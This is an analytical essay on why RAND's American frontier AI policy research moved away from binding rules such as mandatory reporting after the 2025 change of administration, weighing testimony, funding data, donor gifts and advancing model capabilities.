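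The other three would fit less well. Matheny wanted international standards to put "privacy, security, and safety" first, to make AI harder for surveillance states to misuse. He wanted federal buyers to require safety measures, methods that protect privacy, and watermarks for detecting AI-generated text and deepfakes. He also suggested "creating a regulatory framework for AI", based on its risks and benefits for national security, civil liberties and competitiveness.

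RAND was already working on national security before Trump won. But some of Matheny's 2023 concerns are much harder to find in its later frontier AI work. Disinformation, privacy and civil liberties are missing from both Mitre's 2025 testimony and CAST's research areas.

Matheny's next testimony can be compared more closely with Mitre's from March 2025, because both men spoke to the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. Senator Mike Rounds was its senior Republican when Matheny testified on 19 April 2023 and its chairman when Mitre did. Matheny recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, such as any model with more than 100 billion parameters. He also wanted the Defense Department to use its contracts to require cloud companies to screen customers before letting them train large models,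 and to require AI developers to screen their own customers and protect their models from theft.

Biden's order used the same act for its reporting requirement six months later. RAND has since said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That may be true of the drafting, but he had already publicly recommended the order's main legal tool.

Mitre spoke to the same subcommittee two years later and also argued from national defence, but he did not ask for compulsory reporting. Matheny had used the defence argument to support a strict remedy, so it cannot explain why Mitre's was softer. The witness and the subject had also changed, and Trump had just revoked the reporting requirement.

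Continuity does not explain everything, because Pavel and colleagues gave different advice on the same subject in the two periods. They called for new regulatory frameworks in 2023 and put investment in American leadership first in 2025.

### Adapting to a new government

RAND had reasons to be careful in 2025. Senator Cruz had attacked its role in Biden's AI order in September 2024, and it depended on federal agencies for 92 per cent of its US contract and grant revenue in the year to September 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

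RAND's public statements around the change of president emphasised its neutrality. In *looking back on the big policy stories of 2024* (2024), RAND promised to stay "free from partisan or commercial pressures" as a new administration arrived. The first subject in that review was competition with China. Nine days after Trump revoked Biden's order, RAND (2025) published its annual report for 2024, which highlighted the security framework for AI systems and did not mention the order in its summary. These choices look tactful, but they are weak evidence that RAND was adapting to the new administration, because the framework was one of its best-known AI projects of 2024 and staff had probably finished most of the report before the inauguration.

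January 2025 is also an imperfect dividing line. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump won in early November. Researchers who finished papers that winter, such as Mitre and Predd, could already have had the election in mind.

The change in wording is clearer in RAND's September 2026 paper on superintelligence, which RAND introduces by asking how the United States can "secure geopolitical advantage" and navigate the uncertainties. Supporters of the Action Plan would be comfortable with that question, but someone mainly worried about losing control of a superintelligence would probably have asked first whether anyone should build it.

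Much of RAND's behaviour is hard to explain as simple political adaptation. Its researchers published on human extinction and rogue AI, and criticised both threats to sabotage Chinese AI and the sale of chips to China. The Action Plan called for removing references to climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, yet RAND still lists "a transforming climate" among the challenges facing its Global and Emerging Risks division. An organisation trying to please the White House at every turn would have deleted that phrase first, since doing so would have been easy.

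Researchers may have adapted more selectively, by leaving out the proposals least likely to succeed. The best comparison is RAND Europe, where Somani and colleagues were watching the same models but not writing mainly for Washington. They still suggested mandatory reporting in July 2025, so the audience seems to have had a large effect on which remedies researchers proposed. The comparison is imperfect because European governments were already more willing to regulate AI, and Somani and colleagues may have been adapting to their own audience.

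Drafts from the autumn of 2024 would be better evidence, because they could show whether American researchers removed proposals for binding rules after the election. If a later administration favours regulation and RAND's American staff quickly go back to proposing licences and compulsory tests, with no new danger to explain the change, political adaptation will look like the main cause.

### Income and donors

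RAND's income from contracts and grants hardly changed between its 2024 and 2025 financial years, while contributions nearly tripled. The 2025 financial year ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so it includes almost four months under Biden. RAND restated its 2024 accounts to correct an error.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | $426.5 million | $426.2 million |
| Contributions | $32.7 million | $96.7 million |
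| Federal share of US contracts and grants | 89% | 92% |
| Total expenses | $464.5 million | $544.4 million |

The jump in contributions exaggerates how much more RAND had to spend, because accountants record an unconditional promise of several years of funding in the year the donor makes it. Unrestricted gifts, plus earlier gifts that became available for use, came to about $70 million in 2025, up from $33 million in 2024. At the end of September 2025, one donor, whom RAND does not name in the accounts, owed roughly $35 million, about 68 per cent of the promised contributions not yet paid.

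RAND's *How We're Funded* breaks down its 2025 income by source, using a different basis that excludes subcontracts and research RAND initiates itself. Federal agencies provided about $334 million of the $469.7 million total, or 71 per cent. Defence and other national security agencies, including the Army and Air Force, provided $185 million of the federal money, health agencies $73 million and the Department of Homeland Security $58 million. Contributions came to $59 million, foundations gave $32 million and private companies paid less than $3 million. RAND gives this breakdown only for 2025, so it doesn't show which sources grew.

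All these totals include RAND's research on health, schools and the armed forces. They do not show how much the frontier AI teams received, whether the new contributions went to them, or whether any AI project lost a federal contract.

The same problem affects the job cuts of October 2025. According to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, RAND cut more than 11 per cent of its staff worldwide, three weeks after it formed CAST. Casuso's *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (2025) reported 73 job losses among about 800 employees at its Santa Monica headquarters. RAND's spokesman gave no reason. Expenses had risen by 17 per cent while contracts and grants stayed flat, which could explain the cuts without any dispute over AI.

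Individual gifts are more informative. RAND built its Global and Emerging Risks division during a fundraising campaign that had raised more than $466 million by November 2024 from individual donors, foundations and other grantmakers (RAND, 2024). Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made at least seven gifts to RAND for work on emerging technology between April 2023 and September 2025.

| Date | Gift | Use |
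|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training; the research fund; RAND's graduate school; a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training; the research fund |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
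| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary |

Matheny could spend the first six gifts as he chose. The donor's reasons appear in grant notices from Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* praises Matheny's earlier work on technology and security in the intelligence community and the White House. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* repeats the praise, so the donor was backing his judgement as much as any particular project.

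The October 2023 gift matters most in the dispute over the role of politics. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* classes it as funding for work on potential risks from advanced AI, but Matheny used part of it for a centre on China. So a donor worried about dangerous AI was helping to pay for RAND's research on China 15 months before Trump returned to office.

The donor's stated purpose did not change afterwards. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* puts the May 2025 gift under the same heading and lists the same four uses in the same words. Good Ventures may have copied the old notice, so the match is only modest evidence. The later Canary gift is also categorized under potential risks from advanced AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Jaan Tallinn added about $1 million for TASP in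 2025, through a fund that distributes his donations (Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*).

This money helps explain why RAND's researchers could keep studying extinction and rogue AI, but not why they recommended fewer binding rules in their American work, since nothing in the donor's descriptions suggests that the donor wanted fewer.

Donor funding cannot fully protect a research team from politics either. The AI researchers share an employer with teams that depend on federal contracts, and a quarrel over AI regulation could put those contracts at risk. Separating the effect of funding from general caution would require comparing agency-funded and donor-funded papers on the same subject from the same months. Funding would be the likelier cause if only the agency-funded papers avoided recommending binding rules, while caution across the whole organisation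 would be the better explanation if both groups did.

### Stronger models and better tests

AI models became far more capable between RAND's first evaluations in about 2023 and the summer of 2026, so RAND's researchers would have had reason to write more urgently about cyberattacks and biological weapons under any president.

Better testing accounts for part of the change. Sella Nevo told RAND that adding agents to evaluations had revealed many capabilities that earlier tests missed. A model that can use tools and work through a task in several steps can do things it cannot do when it only answers questions. Some of the abilities RAND reported in 2026 may therefore have existed earlier, which would make the change in the models look more sudden than it was.

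Technical progress explains the changes in RAND's findings on biology and cyberattacks better than politics does. Researchers anywhere who test the same models should see its effect, and the *International AI Safety Report* did find it outside RAND. Researchers' conclusions should also change when new models come out, regardless of when administrations change.

But progress in AI is a poor explanation for the change in remedy. More dangerous models usually strengthen the case for examining them before release. The Trump White House briefly considered compulsory approval in 2026 after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do. If capabilities had been the only influence on RAND's American researchers, we would expect them to have asked for stricter rules in 2025 than in 2023.

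The one good technical argument for moving some effort away from developers is that regulators can't hold back capable open models once they are in circulation, so governments need defences that work whoever has the model. This argument supports work on respirators, outbreak detection and software repairs, but it gives no reason to stop examining the next, more capable model before its developer releases it.

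The change of administration is therefore the most likely reason binding rules faded from RAND's work, while stronger models account for much of the new urgency about biology and hacking. RAND was already writing about national security, so neither is needed to explain that focus. The growing emphasis on American advantage probably has several causes, including the administration, China's progress in AI and the models' greater economic value.

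### Three readings of the change

Some of the disagreement about RAND concerns what to call the change. On the most favourable reading, its researchers explained the same dangers to new officials in terms those officials would act on. RAND's spokesperson came close to saying this in the September 2025 statement to Fox News, and Jackson's case for risk management as part of a competitive strategy is a good example. This reading fits RAND's work on model weights and biology, where its main recommendations remained recognisable, but not the reporting rules, which its American researchers largely stopped recommending.

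Conservative critics, such as Fox News and the Washington Examiner in their articles on Matheny, are closer to a second reading, that RAND has continued an old safety agenda under a new name. They have a point about continuity, because Matheny had the same major donor in 2023 and 2025, and it gave for the same purposes. The claim that RAND disguised this agenda is much less convincing. RAND put "extinction risk" and "rogue AI" in the titles of its 2025 papers, and it names Coefficient Giving in its public list of funders. It was also making national security arguments before the political change that supposedly made them necessary.

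The third reading is that RAND's work narrowed, leaving out binding rules and harms to people's rights. Critics were already making part of this argument about RAND's work under Biden, as Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in December 2023, so Trump cannot have caused all of the narrowing.

This third reading fits the American work on frontier AI best, with two qualifications. In October 2025, Mitch and colleagues still included government enforcement among their options for securing models, so the subject was not forbidden. Civil harms may get more attention in RAND's other divisions, which study health, education and ordinary uses of technology, than in this work.

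RAND says politics does not shape its research. On its funding page, it describes its work as "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever the sponsor is, and says philanthropy lets it study questions too big, complex or new for its clients. In its FAQ, RAND says it does "not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes". Matheny's and Alstott's recommendations to Congress were formally their own opinions.

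The same answers describe research topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Researchers can honestly answer a question that a sponsor chose. But a promise of unbiased findings has little bearing on which remedies researchers choose to examine, and those choices are what changed most in RAND's frontier AI work. Clients cannot be responsible for all of them, because RAND says that CAST initiates much of its research itself.
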